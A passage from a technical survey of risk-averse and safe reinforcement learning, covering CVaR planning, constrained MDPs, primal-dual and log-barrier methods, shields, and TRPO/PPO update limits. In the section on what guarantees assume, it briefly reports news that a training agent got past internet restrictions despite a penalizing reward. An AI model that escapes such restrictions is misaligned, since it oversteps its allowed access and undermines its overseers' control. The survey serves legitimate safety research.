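Rigter and colleagues optimize the CVaR of the total return, which covers both the agent's ignorance of the environment and the environment's own randomness. They prove that this equals the expected return against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 5%, the limit is 20, so the adversary could, for example, make a bad model four times as likely and an unlucky sequence of events within it five times as likely. Their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures in which the agent and the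 adversary take turns. They tested it over 2,000 episodes, drawing a new environment from the prior for each.

| Task | Objective | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Mean | 0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| Betting | 20% CVaR | 0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Betting | 3% CVaR | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | Mean | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving | 20% CVaR | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Driving | 3% CVaR | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

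Caution greatly improves the worst outcomes in driving, where the agent doesn't know how long each type of road takes. In the betting game, the most cautious agent almost never bets, so it keeps its 10 units and learns nothing about the odds.

These problems are tiny, and the method scales poorly because the number of histories grows exponentially. With four actions and three possible results for each, there are 12 histories after one step and about 62 billion after ten. The adversary also chooses from a continuous range of actions. The search has to recompute the belief at every node of the tree, which rules out complex priors. A more exhaustive method took 2.4 hours on the betting game, and Rigter and colleagues could not run it on the driving task. A policy gradient version took about ten hours to train for driving and reached a 20% CVaR of only 24.7.

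Later papers explore approximations that need less computation. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) describes an episodic method that leaves the belief out of the state, but calls the method suboptimal. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) holds the belief fixed while planning and takes a low quantile across models at every step. This gives a lower bound on what the policy will achieve, but the bound can be very pessimistic. For 95% confidence in a problem with 25 states, the quantile at each step has to be about 0.2%.

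An exact Bayes-adaptive plan has no learning risk from random policy updates, because the policy never changes. But the approximate search depends on random simulations, and the neural networks that Rigter and colleagues suggest for larger problems would also need training.

### When the data depend on the agent's estimates

An agent can also become cautious without a risk measure in its objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a single decision. An action leads to outcome o with probability P(o), and the agent's estimate V(o) is the average reward it has received after that outcome. If the environment is fixed, the action's estimated value is Σ P(o)V(o), which converges to the true mean, so the agent is risk-neutral.

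Now suppose the environment responds to the agent's current estimates, so that outcome o occurs with probability

ρ(o) = P(o) exp(βV(o)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If β is negative, outcomes become rarer the more the agent values them. The action's estimated value becomes Q = Σ ρ(o)V(o), and its dependence on β follows in three steps.

1. Differentiating ρ(o) with respect to β gives ρ(o)(V(o) − Q), so raising β shifts probability towards outcomes with above-average values.
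2. The derivative of Q is therefore Σ ρ(o)(V(o) − Q)V(o), which is the variance of V under ρ.
3. At β = 0, ρ equals P and Q is the ordinary mean. For small β, Q is therefore approximately E[V] + β Var(V).

Take an action with two equally likely outcomes, worth 12 and 8. The mean is 10 and the variance is 4. With β = −0.1, the better outcome now occurs 40.1% of the time and the worse one 59.9%, so

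Q = 0.401 × 12 + 0.599 × 8 ≈ 9.6

The approximation also gives 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6. The agent would now prefer a certain 9.7 to this gamble, although it still values both outcomes correctly. The entropic measure with the same β gives 9.8 because its penalty is about half as large, so an agent using it would prefer the gamble. If the environment stopped responding to the estimates, the action's value would return to 10.

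Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents this way to choose between an urn with a certain reward and one with random rewards. At β = −1 the agents mostly chose the certain urn, and they took more risk as β increased. At β = 0 they were nearly but not exactly risk-neutral. The suspected causes are the randomness of gradient training and a known tendency of value estimates to be too high, but the experiment didn't test either.

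In ordinary reinforcement learning, the data also depend on the agent's estimates, because the estimates determine which actions it takes. But the environment's response to each action stays fixed, so the derivation doesn't apply. Grau-Moya and colleagues also note that not every dependence produces a risk attitude. The closest case is the bandit that abandoned its best arm after one terrible reward, since its low estimate kept it from collecting the data that would have corrected that estimate.

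### How caution preserves ignorance

A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar actions and so never finds out whether they are safe. Suppose a driver's usual route always returns 10. A new route will return either 6 on every trip or 16 on every trip, and the driver considers both equally likely. If the driver applies CVaR to the next trip alone, the new route is worth trying only when α is above 83%.

Over 100 trips, a driver who never tries the new route gets a total of 1,000. A driver who tries it gets 1,600 if it is good, or 996 if it is bad and the driver returns to the usual route after one trip. A driver who applies CVaR to this total tries the new route whenever α is above about 50.3%. Planning for the whole learning period therefore makes a cautious agent much more willing to explore, but at α = 50% the driver still turns down an even chance of gaining 600 or losing 4.

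Eriksson and Dimitrakakis concluded from their experiments that risk-averse policies explore less. Grau-Moya and colleagues found another drawback in a grid room with marbles. They trained an ensemble on green marbles worth 1 and red ones worth −1, then trained another network to act on the ensemble's estimates in a room that also contained unfamiliar blue marbles. When the blue marbles were bad, the agent later picked up fewer grey marbles, which it had never seen. It also collected slightly fewer green ones, because avoiding both red and grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

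### Optimism while learning a cautious policy

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, let the agent explore boldly in order to learn a cautious policy sooner. Their method raises the estimated CVaR of actions the agent has rarely tried, much as the UCB bonus raises an average reward. If F(x) is the estimated probability of a return of x or less, the algorithm replaces it with

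max(F(x) − c/√n, 0)

for every x below the highest possible return. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the amount of optimism. The change removes probability c/√n from the worst returns and moves it to the best possible one.

Policy A in the first table of this report had ten equally likely returns, of which the lowest three were 2, 9 and 10, and its 20% CVaR was 5.5. With c = 1 and n = 100, the shift is 0.1, which removes the return of 2, so the optimistic CVaR is (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. With n = 10,000, the shift is 0.01 and the optimistic CVaR is 5.9.

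Keramati and colleagues prove that the estimates converge for a fixed policy when a table stores the return distributions, and that with a large enough c they are very likely to be at least as high as the true CVaR. The proof doesn't cover learning a policy. They report that the method found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler exploration strategies did in simulations of machine replacement, diabetes treatment and HIV treatment.

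The method applies caution only to the final policy's returns. During training, the agent seeks out actions whose dangers it hasn't yet learned, so Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

### Caution that rises in unfamiliar states

Schubert, Eimer and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and make the agent more cautious where it has little experience. To measure novelty, they train one network to predict the outputs of another whose parameters are random and fixed. The prediction error tends to be large in states unlike those in the training data. After dividing this error by its running average to get u, they set the CVaR level to

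α = exp(−u)

In a very familiar state, u is near 0 and α is near 1, so the agent maximizes the average return. A state of average novelty gives α = 0.37, and a state three times as novel gives α = 0.05.

On a walking task with obstacles, this method, called ARA, had the lowest failure rate throughout training. By the end, it failed a quarter as often as the risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with a fixed risk level. Returns were broadly similar, although two of the fixed-risk agents did slightly better. When the weight and friction of a four-legged robot varied between episodes, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than any other agent's. On a one-legged hopper, its return was about equal to that of the best fixed-risk agent. These results are averages over five runs.

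Schubert and colleagues also use a small gridworld with lava to argue that no fixed level works everywhere. In one wind condition, failure rates at different levels ranged from 34% to 49%, with an average of 44%. But they tested each level for only 100 episodes. If ten levels all had a true failure rate of 44%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and the worst. The robot results are better evidence, because an α of 0.25 did well on the four-legged robot and badly on the hopper, while an α of 0.75 did the reverse.

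An agent using ARA can still be too cautious to learn what it doesn't know. When the four-legged robot's weight and friction stayed constant, some runs remained cautious and learned poorly, while a successful run learned to walk after about 150,000 steps and then reached new states. Schubert and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of exploration. Caution can therefore increase learning risk, because success depends more on what a run happens to discover early.

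The novelty error also cannot be used to predict a bad update, because α is close to 1 in a familiar state no matter how much the next update might change the policy there.

### Changing the level of caution over time

Later methods try to combine early caution with enough exploration. *DRL-ORA* (2023) adapts the risk level during learning to hedge against epistemic uncertainty. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR across plausible models, but Song and colleagues point out that its regret analysis relies on an exploration bonus that is largest when the agent has the least data. The agent may therefore be least cautious at that stage.

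Song and colleagues use a single quantile level for both purposes. A level below 50% penalizes uncertainty about an action's next state, and a level above 50% rewards it. If the value of the next state has standard deviation σ and the agent has tried the action n times, the average adjustment for large n is about

z_α σ/√n

where z_α is the standard normal quantile, −1.645 for α = 5%. With σ = 10, the penalty is 1.6 after 100 tries and 0.16 after 10,000, so caution fades even at a fixed level.

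Their algorithm also raises the level over time. In planning round k, it is

α = max(1 − δ · r · ln(2k)/√k, α_min)

where r is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, divided by the average for all state-action pairs, and δ and α_min are settings. The table uses δ = 1 and α_min = 10%.

| Planning round | Action tried as often as average | Action tried a fifth as often |
|---|---|---|
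| 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 100 | 47% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 95% |

At any given time, the agent is more optimistic about less familiar actions, whereas ARA would be more cautious about them. Early caution therefore depends on the agent having tried its actions about equally often, or on a larger δ.

Song and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, regret averaged over the prior grows roughly as √T over T steps. As with optimized bandits, low average regret doesn't rule out rare runs with very large losses.

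## Safe exploration: limits on harm while the agent learns

An agent that becomes more cautious in unfamiliar situations can still do a lot of harm while it learns. Safe exploration puts a limit on that harm, during training as well as afterwards. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal to the reward, such as 1 for every collision. If J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost per episode, the task is to

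maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit that the designer sets.

The limit d applies to the average cost over episodes. If d is 10, a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10% counts as safe.

### Which policies have to be safe

Training produces a long series of policies. A safety guarantee may cover only the final policy, the average of all the policies, or every policy the agent tries.

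Suppose the limit is 10 and the expected costs of successive policies alternate between 0 and 20. Their average is 10, so the policies are safe on average, but half of them have twice the permitted cost. If training stops on one of these, the designer deploys a policy that violates the limit.

The average doesn't show the violations because costs below the limit cancel costs above it. Over 1,000 policies, the sum of J_c − d is 0, but the sum of max(J_c − d, 0), which counts only costs above the limit, is 5,000. Harm can continue even under a bound on the second sum. If total violation grows as the square root of the number of episodes, it could be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, although the average per episode falls.

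A designer could use an average guarantee by drawing one of the trained policies at random before each episode. The expected cost would then be 10, but half the episodes would still follow a policy with a cost of 20. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that safety should hold for the single deployed policy.

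A safe final policy does not guarantee safe training, because a car could crash a thousand times before it learns to drive. If every policy the agent tries is safe, their average is safe too, and so is the final policy if it is one of them.

### Primal-dual methods: a price on harm

Primal-dual methods turn the limit into a price, λ. The agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and the algorithm adjusts the price after measuring the policy's cost:

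λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

*CSPO* (2026) points out that this enforces the limit only indirectly, through the growth of the penalty weight λ. That weight rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit.

Suppose a courier robot has a fast route with a return of 15 and a cost of 20, and a slow route with a return of 5 and no cost. The cost limit is 10. With a multiplier λ on cost, the fast route is worth 15 − 20λ and the slow route is worth 5, so the robot prefers the fast route when λ is below 0.5. Suppose also that λ starts at 0.45, its step size η is 0.01, and the robot fully learns the better route before each update to λ. It first learns the fast route and exceeds the limit by 10, which raises λ to 0.55. It then learns the slow route and stays 10 below the limit, which lowers λ to 0.45 again. The cost alternates between 20 and 0 for as long as training lasts. *SGPC* (2026) describes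 a similar cycle in larger problems, where a falling λ lets the reward dominate again and may move the policy back outside the safe set.

The best policy takes the fast route in half of its episodes, for a return of 10 and a cost of 10. No fixed penalty weight λ would lead the robot to this policy. At λ = 0.5, both routes score 5 (return minus λ times cost), so every mixture of them scores the same.

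Tran and colleagues damp the swings by rewarding random choices and pulling λ gently towards 0. In the courier example, a randomness bonus with a weight of 2 stops the alternation. The expected costs of the first three policies become 12.4, 11.3 and 10.6, and later ones approach 10. Every policy during training still exceeds the limit, so damping improves the final policy but doesn't make training safe. The pull on λ also leaves the final cost slightly above the limit, and the designer has to weaken the pull to get closer.

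Tran and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of both the best return and the limit. In the simplest setting where they compare their result with earlier work, the number of episodes needed grows as ε⁻⁶ instead of ε⁻¹⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 64, compared with about 16,000 under the older bound. In their experiment on a small artificial problem, damping produced steadier final policies, consistent with the theory.

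Ruling out even a small violation by the returned policy can take many more training episodes. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed it at all. S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and ζ is the margin by which the safest policies stay below the limit. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, strict safety takes about 400 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

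### Log-barrier methods: staying inside the limit

A log-barrier method pushes the policy away from the limit before it gets there. It maximizes

J_r(π) + w log(d − J_c(π))

where d − J_c(π) is the margin, the room left below the limit, and w sets the strength of the barrier. In the gradient, the push towards lower cost has a weight of w divided by the margin. With w = 0.1, the weight is 0.02 at a margin of 5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01.

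A strong push alone isn't enough, because a large update could still cross the boundary. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) caps each update so that the margin loses at most half its value. A margin of 4 is then at least 2 after one update and at least 1 after two. The algorithm calculates the cap from a low estimate of the margin and a high estimate of how quickly the update would change it, so noisy data lead to smaller steps.

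Their algorithm learns from people's judgements of which outputs are more helpful and which are safe. To estimate the gradient, it runs slightly altered copies of the policy, which could be unsafe even when the policy is safe. The guarantee covers these copies too, so with high probability every policy the algorithm runs stays within the limit.

Chen and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method that guarantees safety only on average. One test used an artificial problem with six states and three safety limits, and ran for 2,000 iterations on each of ten seeds. The other trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for 300 iterations with three seeds. A negative margin means the policy broke a limit.

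| Test | Unsafe policies, primal-dual | Worst margin, primal-dual | Unsafe policies, log-barrier | Worst margin, log-barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0% | +0.052 |
| Artificial problem, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0% | +0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0% | +0.025 |

These violations did not break the primal-dual method's guarantee, which covers only average safety. In the artificial problem they were frequent but small. Each limit required a safety score of at least 3, and the worst scores fell short by about 4% and 6%. The language model's violations were more serious. Its worst margin was below −0.45, compared with −0.9 for a model trained with no safety limit.

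Staying safe during training reduced final performance. The log-barrier method raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method raised it to 2.94. Even the safe policies from the primal-dual run averaged 2.86. A developer who can test unsafe policies harmlessly in a laboratory might therefore get better results by running the primal-dual method and selecting a safe policy afterwards.

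In the language-model test, the algorithm adjusted only eight parameters. Each question had 256 simulated judges, so a full run used about 157 million judgements, more than real people could supply.

### Growing safe sets and shields

Other methods keep a set of options that the agent knows to be safe and extend it outwards. Suppose a robot's expected cost rises by at most 5 for each extra metre per second, and the limit is 10. Measurements at 1 m/s show a cost of at most 4. The robot can then safely try any speed up to

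1 + (10 − 4)/5 = 2.2 m/s

If the cost at 2.2 m/s is at most 7, the safe set grows to 2.8 m/s, and if the cost at 2.8 m/s is at most 9, it grows to 3.0 m/s. Every speed the robot tries is safe as long as the assumed bound of 5 is correct. But the robot will never discover a safe range of speeds beyond an unsafe one. When the set consists of states, the agent must also be able to get back from any new state, or it could enter a safe state and get stuck there.

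A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. It predicts whether a backup policy could still keep the agent safe afterwards, and if not, it substitutes the backup policy's action. Suppose a robot is moving at 3 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away, and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. It needs 3²/2 = 4.5 metres to stop. If it continues for one second, it will have 7 metres left, so the shield allows this. After another second it would have only 4 metres left, so the shield makes it brake when it is 7 metres from the wall.

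If a wet floor reduces the braking to 0.6 m/s every second, the robot needs 7.5 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though the shield works as designed. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that shields typically require an accurate model of the environment and can take a lot of computation to run.

With an accurate model, a shield guarantees that every action is safe, however the last update changed the policy. This protects against learning risk more directly than methods that must predict the effect of each update. But a shield doesn't prevent a loss of return. If an update makes the robot keep driving at the wall, the shield will stop it before it hits the wall, but the robot will collect no reward while it stays there.

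### A backup policy chosen by coin flip

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a backup policy for whole episodes. Before each episode, the algorithm flips a weighted coin to choose between a policy it knows to be safe and a new candidate. If the safe policy costs γ_s and the candidate could cost as much as C, which is above the limit d, the probability of choosing the safe policy is

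ψ = (C − d)/(C − γ_s)

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and the limit for the episode is 10. The safe policy has a cost of 4. The first candidate picks actions at random, so its cost could be as high as 20. The agent then uses the safe policy with probability ψ = 10/16 = 0.625, and the expected cost is at most 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 20 = 10. As the agent gathers data, its upper estimates of the candidates' costs fall, so it tries them more often.

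Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs has zero violation. But "policy" here includes the coin flip. In the example, 37.5% of first episodes would follow a candidate whose cost might be twice the limit. Costs above the limit can therefore still cancel against costs below it, now within a single randomized policy instead of across a series of policies.

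The final policy comes from averaging how often the earlier policies took each action in each state. Expected cost is linear in these frequencies, so the averaged policy is safe if all the earlier ones were. Averaging network parameters does not guarantee safety, and the mixtures of walking policies made that way collapsed.

If the algorithm isn't given a safe policy, it begins with an estimation phase to find one. It may break the limit during this phase, but every policy it runs afterwards stays within it. The total violation has a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training.

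That bound can still be very large. Add five states and two actions to the example, and suppose the best policy has a cost of 4. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the analysis allows an estimation phase of about 220,000 episodes, and each could exceed the limit by 10. If the algorithm is given a safe policy but not its cost, it can run that policy to measure the cost. In a million-episode run, this would take at most about 1,600 episodes, all of them safe. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so these figures show what the proofs permit, not how the algorithm would typically behave.

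### When no cost is acceptable

A limit of ten collisions makes little sense for a robot that works next to people. Wagner and colleagues set the limit at zero. Since costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means practically every episode is free of violations, and no policy can offset the harm done by another.

When the limit d is zero, J_c − d is never negative, so primal-dual methods can never lower λ. If λ starts too high, the agent is permanently too cautious. Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, which does not use λ. Each update must achieve a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the largest reduction in J_c available within a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Always requiring the largest reduction can teach an agent to stay out of a room with one dangerous switch, when it could have learned to leave the switch alone and collect the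 reward inside.

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO and ten other algorithms on seven simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five seeds each. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average return when episodes with a violation count as 0. CPO is designed to keep every update within the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian is a primal-dual version of PPO.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
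|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 |

SB-TRPO combined safety with useful returns better than most of the algorithms it was compared with, although CPO did just as well on Hopper Velocity. On the two Goal tasks, about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still contained a violation after 20 million training steps. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm converges to zero cost if a zero-cost policy exists, but the practical version relies on noisy gradient estimates. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment. They aim only for a safe final policy and leave safe exploration out of scope, because they assume that training takes place where violations do no real damage.

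### What the guarantees assume

Methods that keep every policy safe start from a policy already known to be safe. Chen and colleagues suggest a language model that has already had supervised training, and Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based controller for a car. These are reasonable choices, but someone still has to establish that they are safe, and doing so by trial and error would create the same danger at an earlier stage. A policy that acted at random happened to meet all three limits in Chen and colleagues' artificial problem, but a car steered at random would not be safe.

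The agent also needs a cost signal that covers the harm people care about. The language-model experiment used the same model of harm to simulate judgements and to evaluate the results, so it couldn't reveal any harm that this model overlooks.

Even a correct reward signal may not prevent a violation. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after an agent got past internet restrictions during training, even though the reward signal already penalized this behaviour. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The incident shows that harm can occur during training, but it doesn't show that a policy update caused the harm.

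Barrier methods and growing safe sets also assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in cost. Chen and colleagues prove this for policies that choose actions at random with smoothly varying probabilities. Their proof doesn't cover deterministic policies, such as those of the simulated robots whose return could halve after a single update.

Smoothness can also be too weak to be useful, because the bound on how sharply the cost can curve grows as 1/(1 − γ)². Raising the discount factor γ from 0.85, the value in the artificial problem, to 0.99 makes the bound 225 times as large, which forces the algorithm to take much smaller steps. Assuming a smaller bound speeds up learning but loses the guarantee if the assumption is wrong.

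A limit on average cost makes sense only if the agent can recover from mistakes. Li and colleagues assume that every episode starts afresh, however badly the last one ended, as the cliff-walking agent returns to the start after a fall. A long estimation phase with bounded violation may therefore be acceptable when the cost is wear on a machine, but not when one violation can destroy the machine or kill someone.

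### The two-door problem

No learner can guarantee its own safety without prior knowledge or help. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that look exactly alike. One leads to a reward and the other to a fatal drop, and the agent has no information about which is which.

1. There are two possible worlds, one where the left door is fatal and one where the right door is fatal.
2. The agent observes the same things in both worlds until it opens a door.
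3. It therefore opens the left door with the same probability p in both worlds, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
4. Its chance of dying is p in one world and 1 − p in the other.
5. At least one of these is 50% or more.

A better algorithm or a longer training run doesn't help, because the first informative observation may also be the last.

The agent can reduce its risk by sometimes refusing to open either door. If it refuses with probability q, its chance of dying in the worse of the two worlds is at least (1 − q)/2. To keep the risk below 0.1% in both worlds, it has to refuse more than 99.8% of the time, so it almost never gets the reward. It also needs prior knowledge that waiting is safe, which might not be true in a burning building, for example.

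A person in the same position might throw a stone through each door and listen. This would work only because people already know that throwing a stone is harmless and that the sound will reveal a drop. Someone who has seen the building's plans could also tell the agent which door to take. A known safe policy, an accurate shield or a correct bound on how quickly costs can rise gives a learning agent the same kind of information, and the agent's safety depends on that information being right.

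## Limiting and rejecting policy updates

Shields and cost limits control what the agent does after an update. A more direct way to reduce learning risk is to limit how far an update can move the policy, or to undo the update when the new policy looks worse.

### A bound on the harm from one update

Kakade and Langford's formula gives the exact change in return from an update, but it averages the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy visits. The agent hasn't run the new policy yet, so it doesn't know which states those are. The surrogate estimate uses the old policy's states instead:

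L(π') = J(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A^π(s, a)]

J(π) is the old policy's expected return. The states in the average come from the old policy π and the actions from the new policy π'.

Suppose a robot enters a side passage in 1% of episodes and, once inside, falls into a hole 1% of the time, for a penalty of 100. An update raises both probabilities to 11%. The surrogate evaluates each change as if the other had not happened, so it predicts that the expected penalty will rise by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The expected penalty actually rises from 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.01 to 0.11 × 0.11 × 100 = 1.21, an increase of 1.2. The surrogate omits the interaction between the two changes, which adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.

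The error therefore grows with the square of the policy change. Kakade and Langford used this in 2002 to bound the harm from updates that mix a little of a new policy into the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies that choose actions at random:

J(π') ≥ L(π') − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

Here α is the largest policy change in any state, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the measure of churn, and ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, under the old policy. The proof in outline:

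1. Let both policies use the same random numbers. In any state, they can then pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Two advantages differ by at most 2ε, so the new policy's average advantage in any one state is at most 2αε above or below zero.
3. The surrogate is wrong about step t only if the policies have already chosen different actions, because otherwise both agents are in the same state. The probability of an earlier disagreement is at most αt.
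4. The error at step t is therefore at most 2 × 2αε × αt = 4α²εt. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up all the steps gives the penalty in the bound.

With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, the penalty is 3.96, but the surrogate gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 2, so the bound can't guarantee that any update of this size is an improvement. For such a guarantee, α would have to be below about 0.005 if the surrogate gain were at its maximum, and below about 0.0005 if it were a tenth of the maximum.

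The bound is useless for deterministic policies because an update that changes the action in a single state has an α of 1, which gives a penalty of 39,600.

### What TRPO keeps of the guarantee

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the practical algorithm Schulman and colleagues built on this theory, drops the penalty because it would make the steps very small. TRPO instead maximizes the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit, 0.01 in their experiments. If the divergence were 0.01 in every state, α could be as high as 7%, and the penalty in the bound would be 198.

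The bound depends on the state where the policy changes most, but TRPO limits only the average change, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. For example, an agent in cliff walking might almost always follow the 13-move edge route. If an update changes its behaviour in only one cell, an average divergence of 0.01 allows a divergence of 0.13 in that cell, which is enough to give the agent a 12% chance of stepping off the cliff.

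TRPO would make that change only if it overestimated the advantage of stepping off. Such errors do occur, but the theory behind TRPO assumes that the agent knows every advantage exactly.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) show that limiting the average divergence between the old and new policies is enough to bound how much performance an update can lose. The bound does not guarantee improvement, so a long series of small permitted losses can add up to a large one.

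TRPO worked well in the 2015 experiments. It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. TRPO also had to check each step at the end and shrink it until the surrogate improved and the divergence was within the limit. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw a step cause a catastrophic loss of performance. A version that limited the largest divergence, as in the theory, was feasible only for balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO's usual version.

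Current work on language models has the same gap between theory and practice. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound using the largest divergence over all prompts, but limits an average divergence during training.

### Clipping in PPO

PPO replaces the limit on divergence with a simpler rule. Let ρ again be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A its estimated advantage. For each recorded action, PPO maximizes

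min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the action turned out better than expected. The objective rises until the new policy's probability for that action reaches 0.6 and is flat after that, so this record no longer contributes to raising the probability. If the action turned out worse than expected, the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 0.4. If an update has mistakenly lowered a good action's probability to 0.3, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and training on the record still raises the probability.

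Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ further outside the clipping range, but updates based on other records can still push it far outside, because the network uses the same parameters for every state. If an action's probability is already above 0.83, it can also rise to 1 before ρ reaches the clipping threshold of 1.2. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective doesn't define a formal trust region, although another theoretical framework gives it convergence guarantees.

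Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that some limit on the update was essential in their tests. They trained agents on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, and scaled the scores so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 matched the best result on the task.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping at ±0.1 | 0.76 |
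| Clipping at ±0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping at ±0.3 | 0.70 |
| Fixed KL penalty, four strengths | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, three targets | 0.68 to 0.74 |

The score without a limit is negative because the policy trained on HalfCheetah ended up far worse than a random one. These scores average the last 100 episodes of each run, so they show that clipping prevents lasting failure but not how often returns fell during training. Rahn and colleagues later found PPO policies whose return could halve after one update, even with clipping.

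### When the surrogate rises and the return falls

Clipping makes PPO's objective a cautious estimate of the surrogate, but this caution offers little protection if the surrogate is wrong. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) compared the surrogate with the true return as the policy parameters moved along the direction of an update.

Early in training, the surrogate and the return rose and fell together. Later, with the usual 2,000 or so recorded actions per update, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much better. PPO's steps still lowered the return, so noise in the data can't be the whole explanation.

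The surrogate's inputs were also poor. The value network's predictions differed from the true returns by about 50%, although it fitted its training targets well. Gradient estimates from the usual amount of data correlated weakly with the gradient calculated from millions of actions, and the correlation was occasionally zero or negative.

The agents still kept improving, and Ilyas and colleagues say the reasons are poorly understood. Their plots cover selected agents and stages of training on three tasks. They show that an update can raise the surrogate and lower the return, but not how often this happens in a typical run.

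### Testing a policy before using it

An agent can also keep its old policy until the data show that a new one is better. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe a procedure that never runs the new policy before it has passed a statistical test:

1. Collect episodes with the current policy and put a fifth of them in a training set and the rest in a test set.
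2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's average return, with 95% confidence for example.
4. Switch to the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the required return, such as the old policy's estimated return. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

The separate test set matters because the candidate that scores best out of many may have done so by luck. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes wrongly could reach 10%.

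The procedure evaluates a candidate policy that has never run by reweighting the old episodes. It multiplies each episode's return by the ratio of the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions to the old policy's. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 actions, the episode gets a weight of 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38. A few such episodes can dominate the average, so the lower bound is loose unless there is a lot of data. The procedure also gives a candidate no credit for actions that the old policy never takes, which makes it hard to improve on a deterministic policy.

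On Mountain Car, a standard control task, the strictest bound needed 900 episodes to find a better policy. Cross-validation, which helps avoid candidates that only look good on the training set, reduced this to 400. A bootstrap estimate, which computes the bound by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. The bootstrap can exceed the chosen error rate in principle, but on Mountain Car fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed any version of the test were worse than required, below the permitted 5%.

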